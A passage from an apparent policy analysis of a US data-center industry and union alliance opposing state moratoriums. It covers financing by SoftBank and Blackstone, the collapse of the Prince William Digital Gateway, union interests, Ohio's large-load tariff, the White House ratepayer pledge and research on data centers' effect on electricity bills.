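| New Mexico | No | Under construction | Oracle owns the chips |

The three sites in alliance states add up to nearly 14 gigawatts, though this total is rough because the Ohio figure leaves out cooling and the Texas figure is what the engines could generate at full output. The size of these sites explains why OpenAI would pay for a campaign in Ohio, Georgia and Texas. A moratorium in any one of these states could hold up a campus that the company would struggle to replace quickly.

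### SoftBank and its developer

SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy will build, own and operate the Ohio campus and lease it to OpenAI. SoftBank is also one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. If construction stopped, SB Energy would receive no rent and OpenAI would not have enough computers.

SoftBank agreed to pay $64.6 billion for 13% of OpenAI, according to a Reuters report carried in Chinese by 凤凰网 (*软银第二季度净亏损约70亿美元，数据中心预付款与融资成本双重承压*, 2026). People familiar with OpenAI's latest funding round said it values the company at $1.25 trillion. At that price, 13% would be worth about $160 billion, before any dilution from new shares. Most of that value depends on expected growth, which requires data centers that haven't been built yet.

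SoftBank has borrowed heavily to pay for all this, and its finances make it hard for the company to wait out a delay. Between July and September 2026, its financing costs more than doubled to 462 billion yen (about $3 billion), and it reported a net loss of about $7 billion. Reuters noted that the company is relying on its holdings to gain value faster than its interest bill grows. Its shares had lost almost half their value since early June.

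The same results included a $3.7 billion loss on advance payments for equipment at US data center projects, among them the Ohio campus. Yoshimitsu Goto, the chief financial officer, said competition for power and generating equipment had led SoftBank to buy before it settled the final specifications. When its plans changed, SoftBank couldn't get the deposits back, although it may recover up to $2.1 billion through discounts on later purchases. No state had blocked the project, but a moratorium would put a developer in much the same position, with turbines on order that it couldn't install.

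Far more money is still to be spent in Ohio, where SB Energy plans a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines for the campus, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. Nvidia, whose chips will fill the buildings, has agreed to support the credit for roughly the first half of the project. Deutscher cites a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia would cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI dropped the lease and no other tenant appeared, and would make up a shortfall of as much as $105 billion if SB Energy had to sell the site. Those terms protect SB Energy if OpenAI leaves, but they may be less useful if the state prevents the campus from being finished while OpenAI still wants it.

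SB Energy is also due to build and operate a 1.2-gigawatt data center for OpenAI in Milam County, Texas, northeast of Austin. OpenAI and SoftBank announced the plan in January 2026 and said they would each invest $500 million in SB Energy. So two of the seven states account for much of the company's business with its main customer.

That matters even more because SoftBank wants to list SB Energy on the stock market. According to reports in August, the listing could come as early as September, at a valuation of up to $50 billion. By November it still hadn't happened, though Nvidia's promised investment had grown from $1.5 billion to $3 billion. Anyone buying the shares would have to judge how likely Ohio and Texas are to let SB Energy finish the projects it has started.

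### Blackstone and QTS

Blackstone bought QTS in 2021 and the Australian operator AirTrunk in 2024. It now owns more than $150 billion of data centers worldwide, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by the Chinese financial journalist 鲍 in *AI鬼故事”不断！“老牌PE”黑石意外退出“全球最大数据中心园区*. A moratorium in Ohio or Texas would not affect AirTrunk, so only part of that portfolio is at risk from American state politics.

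Blackstone's interests are more mixed than those of OpenAI or SoftBank. A moratorium would stop QTS from building new campuses, which is how it makes its money. But it would also limit the supply of data centers while demand keeps growing, which would tend to raise rents at those Blackstone already owns. In May 2026, Blackstone took public a trust that buys completed, leased data centers, and the trust's shareholders might do quite well under a moratorium.

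In the summer of 2026, Blackstone also agreed to sell its interests in three Northern Virginia data center sites to Digital Realty, another large operator, for $3.5 billion. Digital Realty was to pay $2.3 billion of that in its own shares, so Blackstone would keep much of its exposure to the industry. Bao writes that some investors saw the sale as the start of a retreat, because Blackstone's subsidiary gave up one of the world's largest planned data center projects within days of the sale.

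### How residents stopped the Digital Gateway

That project was the Prince William Digital Gateway in Northern Virginia. QTS and Compass Datacenters planned as many as 37 buildings with 22 million square feet of floor space, on about 2,100 acres along a rural road next to Manassas National Battlefield Park. Some buildings would have been 100 feet tall. The Piedmont Environmental Council, which opposed the project, estimated that it would need 3 to 6 gigawatts of power and counted 14 substations in the plans. Estimates of the investment run from $5 billion to over $100 billion, possibly because some include the computers and others only the buildings.

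The idea came partly from local landowners interested in selling to developers, who approached members of the county board in late 2020, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026). The board changed the county's long-term land use plan in November 2022 to make room for data centers. It narrowly approved the rezonings in December 2023, after a hearing that lasted about 27 hours.

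Ann Wheeler, who chaired the board at the time, wanted the county to depend less on homeowners' property taxes. She said the county expected about $65 million in revenue from data centers in its 2020 budget and about $550 million in its 2027 budget. Residents were turning down more data centers even though the industry already paid for a lot of their public services.

A homeowners' association, the American Battlefield Trust and individual residents sued. In August 2025 a circuit court judge voided the rezonings, and in March 2026 the Virginia Court of Appeals unanimously upheld the decision, according to Potomac Local News' *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026). The courts found that the county hadn't given the public proper notice; they didn't decide whether the battlefield was a good place for data centers. Bao reports that the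 complaint concerned newspaper announcements, the first two of which appeared less than the required six days apart.

A county can usually fix a mistake like that by publishing the notices again and holding another vote, but this county didn't want to. Voters had removed the board members who supported the project, and the new board dropped its own appeal in April 2026. Compass also left, in April according to Potomac Local News and in May according to Bao. QTS then had to pay for the appeal alone, and had no partner to share the cost of roads and power lines if it won. On 2 July it withdrew its appeal to the state's supreme court, and Reuters' *Blackstone’s QTS terminates Digital Gateway data center project in Virginia* (2026) reported the end of the project the same day. Betsy Merritt of the National Trust for Historic Preservation told Northern Virginia Magazine that public opposition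 "was ultimately what killed the project itself".

QTS helped launch the alliance less than three months later. Its experience explains why a developer would want to settle terms with officials early, but it also suggests that standards have limits. The opponents objected to the location because part of the land was core battlefield by the National Park Service's definition and the site lay outside the county's data center district. Rules on electricity prices would not have addressed those objections, nor would rules on water, since Wheeler said the buildings would have used air cooling. A rule keeping data centers inside that district might have addressed them, but it would have ruled out the site.

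Virginia had no moratorium, either. Residents of Prince William County needed only an ordinary zoning lawsuit and an election, and both would still have been available if the state had promised not to pause construction. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group, which tracks the industry, said that local opposition and a shortage of power are moving investment from Northern Virginia toward Texas and the Midwest. Several of the alliance's seven states are in those regions, and opponents there can copy what worked in Prince William County.

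### The builders that haven't joined

Most of the largest data center builders, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta, aren't members of the alliance. Oracle's absence is harder to explain, since it helped announce Stargate and is OpenAI's partner in Michigan and New Mexico. Vantage is building OpenAI's campus in Texas and Nvidia is guaranteeing part of the one in Ohio, but neither is a member.

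Google, Meta and Microsoft already belong to another group, the AI Infrastructure Coalition, which also includes utilities and the oil company ExxonMobil, according to Axios' *AI Infrastructure Coalition launches to push pro-AI policies* (2025). QTS belongs to both the coalition and the alliance. A company may stay out of the alliance because it prefers to use its own lobbyists, so its absence doesn't necessarily mean it disagrees with the alliance's aims.

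The absence of companies such as Amazon and Microsoft weakens any voluntary offer the alliance makes. Thomas lists a Texas gas plant, larger than the one at Stargate Frontier, for an Amazon data center, and Chevron is seeking approval for another in the state that would serve Microsoft. If the alliance's members promised Texas officials that they would protect other customers from higher bills, neither Amazon nor Microsoft would have to do the same. Officials could solve this by writing the promise into law. Companies outside the alliance would then have to follow rules that their competitors had helped write, but they would also benefit if the alliance prevented a moratorium, without having paid for the campaign.

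### What the unions gain

The five unions cover most of the skilled work inside a data center. Electricians install the power equipment, pipefitters build the cooling loops, sheet metal workers make the ducts, ironworkers put up the frame, and insulators wrap the pipes. By their own counts, the IBEW has more than 800,000 members including retirees, the UA more than 350,000, SMART about 200,000 and the ironworkers about 130,000. The insulators' union is much smaller. Many of these members do not work on data centers. The IBEW also represents utility workers, for example, and SMART represents railroad crews.

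The building trades have had plenty of work. North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), an umbrella organization of 14 unions that includes all five, had a record number of members and apprentices in 2025, according to Fortune. Its president, Sean McGarvey, compared the growth to that of the 1950s. He credited data centers, power plants, and the factories and grid projects that the Biden administration subsidized. Some of those power plants are being built because of data centers, so a halt to data center construction would also take away some of the unions' power plant work.

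A halt to data center building in one state might not put many union members out of work at first. OpenAI has estimated that it needs about 20% more skilled tradespeople than there are now, according to GBCA, a contractors' association in Philadelphia. With labor that scarce, an electrician whose project stops can probably find another job, though perhaps far from home. The greater danger for the unions is a later slump. An electrician's apprenticeship usually takes about five years, so people who start in 2026 will need work around 2031. If several states stop building data centers, the unions will have trained more people than they can place.

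In March 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with NABTU to support union jobs and expand apprenticeships, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets on union labor to scale AI infrastructure* (2026). GBCA reports that the partnership includes $1.5 million for training and recruitment. NABTU says its training nonprofit, TradesFutures, has more than 270 programs in 34 states that prepare people for apprenticeships, so OpenAI's money would come to less than $6,000 per program. The $1.5 million is a very small amount for a company that expects to spend $856 billion on computing and infrastructure, and it can't be the main reason the unions joined.

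The promise of union work is worth much more. The Michigan campus will be the first data center built under OpenAI's agreement with the building trades, according to NABTU's *North America's Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement*. The developers of the Ohio campus have also signed a memorandum of understanding with NABTU. Such a memorandum usually states only the parties' intentions, and the binding terms come later in a project labor agreement.

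The unions have made similar arrangements with investors outside the alliance. On 6 August 2026 BlackRock (2026) announced that it and the AI Infrastructure Partnership had signed a memorandum with NABTU. BlackRock is an asset manager and has no connection with Blackstone's role in the alliance. The investors said their list of expected projects would help the unions plan how many workers they will need. The building trades therefore gain from construction by any developer, while OpenAI would be happy to see a rival's project fail if its own went ahead.

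Agreements like these may matter most in the alliance's less unionized states. Texas, Georgia, Iowa, Indiana and South Carolina all have "right-to-work" laws, which forbid contracts that make workers pay a union as a condition of employment. Nonunion contractors do much of the building, especially in the southern states. Unions there have less work to protect and more to gain, because a large developer that promises to hire union labor can bring in members they would struggle to recruit one contractor at a time. If the developers won't make that promise in Texas or South Carolina, the unions there will have campaigned for jobs that mostly go to nonunion workers.

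Unions can also get what they want directly from lawmakers. New York's legislature put labor protections into the same bill as its moratorium, so even a bill to stop construction can contain terms that construction unions like. A union that joins the alliance will find it harder to support a pause in exchange for better labor rules, at least in public.

### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

OpenAI says the Ohio campus will create 35,000 jobs during its six-year construction and 2,500 long-term operating jobs, or 14 construction jobs for every permanent one. Opponents of data centers often cite such ratios to argue that a town gives up land and power for very few lasting jobs.

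The announcement doesn't explain how OpenAI counted the 35,000 construction jobs. At the Center for Strategic and International Studies' rate of about five person-years per megawatt, 8 gigawatts would take about 40,000 person-years. Spread evenly over six years, that is fewer than 7,000 people at a time, though building the power plants would add to that number. So the 35,000 is probably either the total years worked or everyone employed there at some point, rather than the number of workers on site at once. Pike County has only about 27,000 residents, so most of the crews will have to come from elsewhere.

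If the campus's 2,500 permanent jobs last for the 20 years of the lease, they will provide 50,000 person-years of work, somewhat more than the estimate for building the campus. That would be a lot of steady jobs for a county of that size, but few for the amount of electricity, at about one job for every three megawatts. The jobs also depend on OpenAI finishing the whole campus and keeping the lease. If construction stopped after the first 800 megawatts, the county would presumably get far fewer.

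Construction jobs and permanent jobs mostly go to different people. At the same center's estimate of 1,800 hours of electricians' work per megawatt, the Ohio campus would need about 14 million hours, enough for about 1,200 electricians working full time for six years. IBEW members would do much of that work if the union agreement holds. The operating staff will include technicians who replace servers and look after the cooling system, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't say that they will belong to a union. So a construction union can have good reason to support a project that creates few permanent jobs, and a county commissioner can have equally good reason to ask for more of them.

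Published job numbers for the same site can also vary widely. NABTU expects the Michigan campus to employ more than 2,500 tradespeople and apprentices, over three times the roughly 700 union workers that Obando reported at the groundbreaking. The smaller number may cover only one contractor or one stage of the work. Officials given a jobs figure should ask how many people will work in a typical month, and for how many months.

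### Disagreement within the labor movement

Other unions worry about what AI will do to their members' jobs. Sean O'Brien, president of the Teamsters, is campaigning to keep robotaxis and self-driving trucks off the road unless they carry a human "safety operator," according to Bomey. Peter Finn, a Teamsters vice president, said robotaxis are "designed to get rid of the driver". The AFL-CIO, the largest US labor federation, wants states to stop employers from using AI to watch their workers, and to require human oversight when AI makes health care decisions. Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers, has criticized the idea that technology should be used to cut jobs and raise profits.

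These are objections to how companies use AI, and none of them requires a ban on data centers. A legislator could satisfy both the Teamsters and the IBEW by voting for a safety operator in every truck and for a new data center. The organizations also overlap. The alliance's five unions all belong to the AFL-CIO, and the Teamsters, who haul materials to construction sites, belong to NABTU. Law360's *Coalition Shows Tension In Union Response To Data Centers* describes the alliance as exposing "some tension" within labor, which seems about right.

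But the data centers run the AI systems that the other unions fear. A truck driver who expects to lose work to AI has little reason to help an electrician build them. Arthur Wheaton, director of labor studies at Cornell's ILR Buffalo Co-Lab, told Bomey that many unions will accept a technology if it comes with training and doesn't replace jobs. He doesn't expect unions to agree about AI, because "One loses, the other might gain".

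The building trades have replied mainly by talking about their own members. Cooper of the IBEW warned that blanket bans would "threaten good middle-class jobs". Michael Coleman, SMART's general president, said workers and communities should have "a seat at the table" as companies build. None of the union leaders Nichols quotes at the launch discussed the jobs AI might replace. Their strongest argument on that point is probably that a moratorium in Ohio wouldn't save a truck driver's job there, since software running in another state can drive the truck just as well. This is a good argument against a ban in one state, but a much weaker one against a national ban.

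The bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would turn this tension into open conflict by making the electricians' work depend on the kind of AI safeguards the other unions want. If state lawmakers copy that approach in 2027, a union that wants limits on AI would gain from supporting a pause, and the alliance could no longer count on the rest of the labor movement not to oppose it.

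## What standards could replace a ban

The alliance offers standards in place of moratoriums, but it's still unclear what they would require. Nichols provided no text at the launch, and no draft has appeared in news coverage since. Waiting to write the standards with officials in 2027 makes some sense for a group that wants to look like a partner, but it leaves those officials with little to weigh against a moratorium.

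Some of the alliance's members have made commitments separately. OpenAI signed a White House pledge on electricity costs in March 2026, and QTS backed the same pledge in July. The alliance has polled Ohioans on promises about electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue, so its standards will probably cover those topics. State and federal officials have written or proposed much more detailed rules.

### The kinds of rule on offer

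Most of the proposals concern grid upgrades, new power supply, water, disclosure, local benefits or labor. Companies can make voluntary commitments on any of these. The table shows how each kind of commitment usually becomes binding and what a developer then risks by breaking it, though the details vary by state.

| Subject | Usual binding form | Who enforces it | What a breach can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
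| Grid upgrades | Large-load tariff | The utility, under the state utility commission | Minimum bills, loss of collateral, disconnection |
| New power supply | Statute or condition of a grid connection | Utility commission or grid operator | A delayed or refused connection |
| Water | Permit or supply contract | State environmental agency or local water utility | Fines, reduced supply, loss of the permit |
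| Disclosure | Filing requirement | The body that handles the application | A stalled application or a lost place in the queue |
| Local benefits | Contract with the town or county | The local government, in court | Damages or a court order |
| Labor terms | Project labor agreement | Unions and contractors, through arbitration | Back pay or another award |

Rules on grid upgrades are the furthest along. Many are large-load tariffs, special prices and contract terms for very large users that are meant to keep their costs off other customers' bills. For the high-voltage lines under federal oversight, the Energy Department proposed that facilities of 20 MW or more pay 100% of the cost of the network upgrades they need, according to the law firm White & Case. On 18 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued six orders on how regional grid operators connect users above 50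 MW (Wilson and Li, 2026, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*). The operators have to justify their current rules or propose new ones. But Texas runs its own grid largely outside FERC's jurisdiction, and Georgia and South Carolina don't belong to a regional operator. In those three of the alliance's seven states, the state still mostly decides who pays for the grid.

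A data center that pays for every wire it needs can still leave a region short of power plants, so some proposals require developers to supply their own power. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill in March 2026 that would make all data centers use their own off-grid power sources, according to Construction Executive's *Data Center Debate* (2026). This would protect ratepayers very well, but it would often mean building a gas plant next to the data center, which would expose neighbors to its exhaust. It would also prevent data centers from selling spare power to the grid or supplying it from their backup generators during a shortage.

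Water rules are hard to standardize because sites differ so much. A federal laboratory estimated that US data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023. That averages roughly 16,000 gallons a day for each of some 3,000 data centers, about as much as 50 homes use, but the heaviest users can consume about 300 times that. National totals are little help to a town with one very large site and a small aquifer. A limit on water can also increase electricity use, because a data center that doesn't evaporate water usually needs more power to stay cool.

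QTS launched a $1 billion global water pledge in September 2026 and aims to become "water positive" by 2035. Companies generally use that phrase to mean their conservation projects return more water than their sites consume. But a project in one river basin doesn't replace water taken from another, so a town worried about drought would do better with a limit on water use in the site's water contract.

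Local governments can write rules like that themselves. *Fort Worth's Data Center Test* (Chernicoff, 2026) describes a framework that Fort Worth, Texas, is considering, which covers cooling design, noise, setbacks from neighbors and accountability for grid power. A city can usually enforce such rules by withholding an occupancy permit, a serious threat to a developer that has already finished the building and installed the chips.

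Disclosure is inexpensive for developers but can weaken their bargaining position. Grid planners mainly want to know which requests are real. According to RMI, an energy research group, FERC proposed deposits or milestones along with data disclosure, partly to reduce duplicate requests for the same project. Residents are more likely to want to know which company will use the building, how much water the building is expected to use and how much its tax breaks are worth. A standard that covers only the grid planners' questions would leave out much of what people argue about at town meetings.

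Local benefits depend heavily on how well a town negotiates. "If you don't ask, you're never gonna get," said Robert Bair, who leads Pennsylvania's building trades council, in Construction Owners' *Data Center Boom Fuels Union Growth*. QTS has offered a lot in Fayette County, Georgia, where it has a large campus. In October 2026 it announced $14 million for home energy repairs there, which could help more than 800 homeowners, or an average of up to about $17,500 each. It also broke ground on a fire station with the city of Fayetteville. Neither helps other counties, and QTS can decide how much to offer the next one unless that county gets a contract before approving the site.

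Labor terms are the easiest for the alliance's members to agree on, since the companies need skilled workers and the unions supply them, but they are harder to write into law. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require project labor agreements for building the power sources. Construction Executive, a magazine from a trade group for mostly nonunion contractors, objected that this would shut out 98% of the industry. That seems overstated, because nonunion firms can generally bid on such jobs if they accept the agreement's terms. But many don't want to, and they have influence in states like Texas and South Carolina.

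### How one customer's costs reach everyone's bills

Suppose a developer asks a utility for 500 MW. The utility's lines can't carry that much, so it builds new lines and a substation. It then asks the state utility commission to let it recover the cost over several decades, plus a return on its investment. The commission divides the utility's total costs among classes of customers, such as households and large industry, largely according to how much power each class uses at peak times. Finally, it sets each class's prices by dividing that class's share of the costs by the amount of electricity it expects the class to buy.

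If the data center opens late or uses much less power than it asked for, the utility still has to pay for the line but has fewer sales to spread the cost over. When the utility next asks the commission to adjust its prices, other customers make up the difference.

Ratepayers typically share the cost of power plants and lines that serve customers broadly, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. This works well when a new line makes everyone's supply more reliable, but less well when only one customer needed it. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025), a paper from Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, argues that utilities competing for big technology companies can offer them discounts and recover the money by charging other customers more.

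The data center can also lower other customers' bills if it uses all 500 MW and pays more than it costs to serve, because the extra money covers part of the utility's existing costs. The effect on bills therefore depends heavily on how accurate the developer's forecast was and who pays if it was wrong.

Costs can also spread through the wholesale market, where utilities and other suppliers buy power, and a tariff for one utility's lines can't prevent this. In PJM, the regional grid that covers Pennsylvania, most of Ohio and part of Indiana, suppliers also pay power plants to be available in future years, at prices set by auction. If data centers add demand faster than developers can build plants, those prices rise for customers across the region, including those in towns with no data center. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the consulting firm E3,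 attributes part of the change between two recent PJM auctions to growing demand, mainly from data centers.

### What Ohio's tariff requires

Ohio has one of the clearest examples of a binding standard. AEP Ohio, which delivers electricity to Columbus and a large part of the state, had stopped connecting new data centers in central Ohio because it lacked the transmission capacity to serve them. In May 2024, it proposed special terms for data centers. The state's utility commission approved a version on 9 July 2025 and told the company to lift its moratorium as soon as possible, according to the commission's announcement (PUCO, 2025).

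AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* requires large new data centers to pay for a minimum share of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The 12 years consist of a ramp-up period of up to four years and then eight more. *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026), from the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's advocate for residential customers, gives the usual figure of 85% for the minimum, but the share is that high only for contracts of about 117 MW or more. A data center with a 50 MW contract has to pay for at least 36.25 MW, or 72.5%. If 85% of a customer's highest monthly demand in the previous 11 months is more than the minimum based on its contract, the minimum rises to that amount.

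The tariff doesn't apply to new data centers below 25 MW. It also exempts data centers that already had service or a contract for it, although a pending rate case could change that. Minimums are lower during the ramp-up, when the contract can start at 50% of the full capacity.

This example uses invented numbers. A grid upgrade costs $40 million a year, and a data center has reserved 500 MW, so the utility charges it $80,000 per megawatt. The data center uses only 200 MW. If it pays only for what it uses, it pays $16 million and leaves $24 million for others. If it must pay for at least 85% of the capacity it reserved, it pays for 425 MW, or $34 million, and leaves $6 million. The table divides the remainder among one million households. It also includes a 65% minimum, which AEP Ohio's earlier tariff had, according to the law firm Vorys.

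| How the utility bills | Megawatts paid for | Data center pays per year | Left for others | Per household per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual use | 200 | $16 million | $24 million | $24 |
| 65% minimum | 325 | $26 million | $14 million | $14 |
| 85% minimum | 425 | $34 million | $6 million | $6 |

In practice businesses would share the remainder, so households would pay less than this for one upgrade. But a utility with ten such customers could have an upgrade like this for each. The 85% minimum removes three quarters of the shortfall in this case. The remaining shortfall would be $6 million a year even if the data center used no power.

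The main difference between the tariff and a promise is that customers can't simply walk away from the minimum bill. A data center that shuts down early still owes the minimum charges. It can leave only after five years beyond the ramp-up, and must pay a fee equal to 36 months of those charges. A developer that cancels before the power is on, or delays by more than a year, must reimburse AEP Ohio for everything the utility spent on the connection.

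Customers without both strong credit ratings and plenty of cash must also provide a guarantee or collateral worth half the minimum charges for the full term. In the illustration, with a four-year ramp-up, the minimum charges would total about $370 million over 12 years, so the data center would have to put up about $185 million. That should discourage anyone from reserving power in five places for one building.

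The tariff still leaves some gaps. Transmission lines last for decades, so if a data center leaves after its 12 years, other customers may have to finish paying for the line. AEP Ohio delivers power but doesn't generate it, because Ohio separated the two businesses years ago. The tariff therefore protects households from paying for unused lines, but not from PJM auction prices, which also end up in their bills.

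Microsoft, Amazon, Google, a Meta subsidiary and the Data Center Coalition signed a rival settlement, while the commission's staff and the Consumers' Counsel joined AEP Ohio in the one the commission adopted. The Consumers' Counsel says the companies' version would have shifted more costs onto residential bills. None of the alliance's four corporate members is listed among the rival settlement's signers. If the alliance endorsed Ohio's terms for the other six states, it would be offering terms that several of the largest builders resisted.

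### A pledge compared with a rule

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House on 4 March 2026. They agreed to build, bring or buy the new power they need and to pay for all the delivery upgrades their data centers require. They also promised to negotiate separate rates with utilities and pay those rates "whether they use the electricity or not," according to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Ohio's minimum charge is based on the same idea. The remaining commitments are to hire and train local workers and, when possible, to make backup generators available to the grid during shortages. The pledge does not limit water use or noise.

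In the *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation*, issued the same day, President Trump made the stronger claim that the companies "guarantee" data centers' energy needs won't increase household electricity costs. A company can't really guarantee that, since household costs depend partly on how other large users affect wholesale prices. Neither document names anyone to check the companies' bills or sets a penalty. CEPR, a left-leaning economic think tank, called the pledge "a pinky swear with no enforcement mechanisms".

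In July, 23 governors joined the pledge, and the White House counted at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities (Boak and Daly, 2026, *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*). All 23 governors were Republicans, and they included the governors of six of the alliance's seven states. Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, did not sign. In the version the White House published, the governors promise to carry out the pledge's principles "to the greatest extent possible" in their positions, which leaves them a lot of discretion. A governor's signature also doesn't bind a successor, such as Hinojosa in Texas.

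On 23 July, the day the governors joined, QTS issued its own statement, in which it supported paying for infrastructure "without shifting project-related costs to residential customers" (QTS, 2026). Greason, its co-chief executive, said "we understand that we should be held accountable", but QTS did not specify in the statement who would hold it accountable or how. "Project-related costs" would include a substation for a QTS campus but probably not a higher price at a regional auction. The statement also doesn't mention small businesses.

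The statement's commitment on roads is easier to enforce. QTS said it had committed that week to pay the full cost of road and traffic upgrades near its campus in Eagle Mountain, Utah. A city can write a promise like that into a development agreement and sue if the company doesn't pay. If the promise is about electricity, officials can ask the utility commission to put it into a tariff.

Turning a pledge into a rule means settling details that the pledge leaves open, and a company can support the principle while disputing those details. Utility Dive reports that Microsoft cited the pledge when it told FERC it was "fully committed" to paying for infrastructure related to its data centers. In the same case, Microsoft objected to a transmission company's proposed minimum charge and early termination fee in Wisconsin, arguing that large users could end up paying twice and that the terms didn't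 protect the local utility's other customers. Those objections may well be right, but officials can't infer much about a company's position on a particular tariff from the fact that it signed the pledge.

Congress has considered giving the pledge some legal weight. The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act, its September bill on data centers' energy costs, by 417 to 3, according to Roll Call. The committee text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) sets a standard under which utilities would design rates to recover the "full, incremental cost" of upgrades from the large customer that needs them. But states could decline the standard, and the sponsor, Representative Gabe Evans, said the bill "does not impose a federal mandate," according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers' Growing Energy Demands*. Senator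 Heinrich said the bill would do nothing meaningful about costs. Allison Clements, a former FERC commissioner, called it a useful expression of support for what states were already doing but expected little direct change from it.

A state utility commission can adopt that standard without waiting for Congress. It can also cite the commitments the companies signed, since a developer that has promised to pay for unused power will have trouble arguing in public that a minimum charge is unfair.

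### Whether data centers have raised bills

The research so far suggests that data centers have had a fairly small effect on the average household's bill, with larger effects in some regions. The estimates range from a modest rise to a modest fall.

Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell published the most critical of the recent studies in *Nature Energy* in November 2026. They studied roughly 4,000 built and planned data centers, along with power demand and construction on four large US grids between 2020 and 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026) reports their estimate that data center growth caused $8.25 billion of infrastructure costs in 2025. Data centers paid $3.12 billion of that, or 38%, and residents paid most of the other $5.13 billion. Lower-income, rural households bore a disproportionate share, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on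 lower income* (2026). Feng and You also estimated that data centers raised 2025 wholesale prices by nearly 17% around Dallas and Fort Worth.

A working paper by Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania found much less to worry about. They matched 385 data centers with price and sales data from 42 utilities, and estimated what prices would have been without the capacity added between 2020 and 2025. Data centers raised residential prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour and industrial prices by $5.40, according to *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026). Those amounts were about 4% of the increase in residential prices over the period and 15% of the increase in industrial prices. An average home would pay about $18 more a year.

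The Harvard and Penn researchers also found no discernible price increase from the big technology companies' own data centers, but did find one from colocation centers, which provide space to other businesses. QTS builds data centers for other companies to use, so it is closer to the colocation group. The researchers found smaller effects on households where the utility had experience with large industrial customers and was already using more of its infrastructure. Nordqvist notes that Netessine was an Amazon Scholar until April 2026 and that the researchers received no research funding from the companies discussed.

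The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. If the country's roughly 130 million households split the whole $5.13 billion in the Cornell study evenly, each would pay about $40. Households on the four grids would actually pay more, since those grids don't cover everyone. The Cornell study examined who paid for particular infrastructure, while the Harvard and Penn study estimated the net effect on prices, which includes any savings from selling more electricity. Data centers could pay well under half of the costs they cause, as the Cornell study found, and still account for only a small part of the rise in bills.

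Researchers at MIT came to a similar amount over a longer period, estimating that data centers raised average residential electricity prices by 2.1% between 2010 and 2024, a result also reported in EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). At the July 2026 price of 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour, 2.1% of an average home's bill is about $40 a year.

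Other studies found no rise, or a fall. Ryan Wiser of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and colleagues found in 2025 that average prices tended to rise less where electricity sales grew more. But data centers may choose places with cheap power, which could hide an increase that they cause. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), used a statistical method to try to correct for this, and still found that data centers modestly lowered average retail rates between 2015 and 2024. Slashdot's *Do Data Centers Have a Smaller Effect on Electricity Prices* (2026), which excerpts a Washington Post article, gives an EPRI estimate of a 4% drop in household electricity prices as data center capacity doubled between 2019 and 2024. Much of EPRI's funding comes from utilities, which profit from selling more power, but independent researchers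 have found small effects too.

These averages cover years when many utilities had capacity to spare, and much of the AI build-out came later. Average US electricity prices roughly kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024 and then rose faster than inflation in 2025, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, 2026), a literature review written at Columbia University with support from Google.org. The review attributes the 2025 rise to several regional factors rather than to growing demand alone. It warns that prices could behave differently if data centers keep growing faster than the grid.

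PJM is the main exception to the reassuring results. The Washington Post article says that data centers in the region have pushed some costs onto residential customers, and E3 notes that Berkeley Lab's findings didn't hold there. The effect varies even within PJM. *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?* (Tuvel, 2026) concluded after a year of research that the answer was "mostly not yet".

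*Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices*, a slide presentation from December 2025 (Wiser, 2025), has the subtitle "It could go either way", which is probably the fairest reading of the evidence. This is a good argument for standards, because if the effect on prices depends on contracts and spare capacity, officials can influence it. It is a weaker argument for a moratorium on the grounds of electricity bills alone. Many opponents have other objections, such as noise, water and what AI will do to their jobs, which no electricity tariff will resolve.

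### Pausing first or regulating during construction

Critics of the industry want a pause because they think officials can't write good rules while developers are still building. In a December 2025 video, Sanders called for a national moratorium to "give democracy a chance to catch up", Construction Executive reports. He also wanted to ensure that the technology benefits people besides the very rich. That would take much longer than a year, and few state legislatures could achieve it.

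The practical case for a pause is stronger. New rules usually spare existing projects, as Ohio's tariff does. A developer who expects stricter terms next year therefore has a reason to sign a contract this year and escape rules that might otherwise have applied for decades. In Texas, where developers plan hundreds of data centers, a single legislative session could make a big difference. A pause also gives companies a reason to help finish the rules quickly. New York's order works roughly this way, since by one reading it lasts until the state completes its environmental study.

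The industry and its allies reply that a state can pause only its own construction, so the investment will go elsewhere. "If you don't take all that money, somebody else is going to take it," Trump told governors and executives in July. He is surely right about some projects. A company looking for a place to train AI models can often choose between several states, and it may not come back after it has bought land and ordered equipment for another site.

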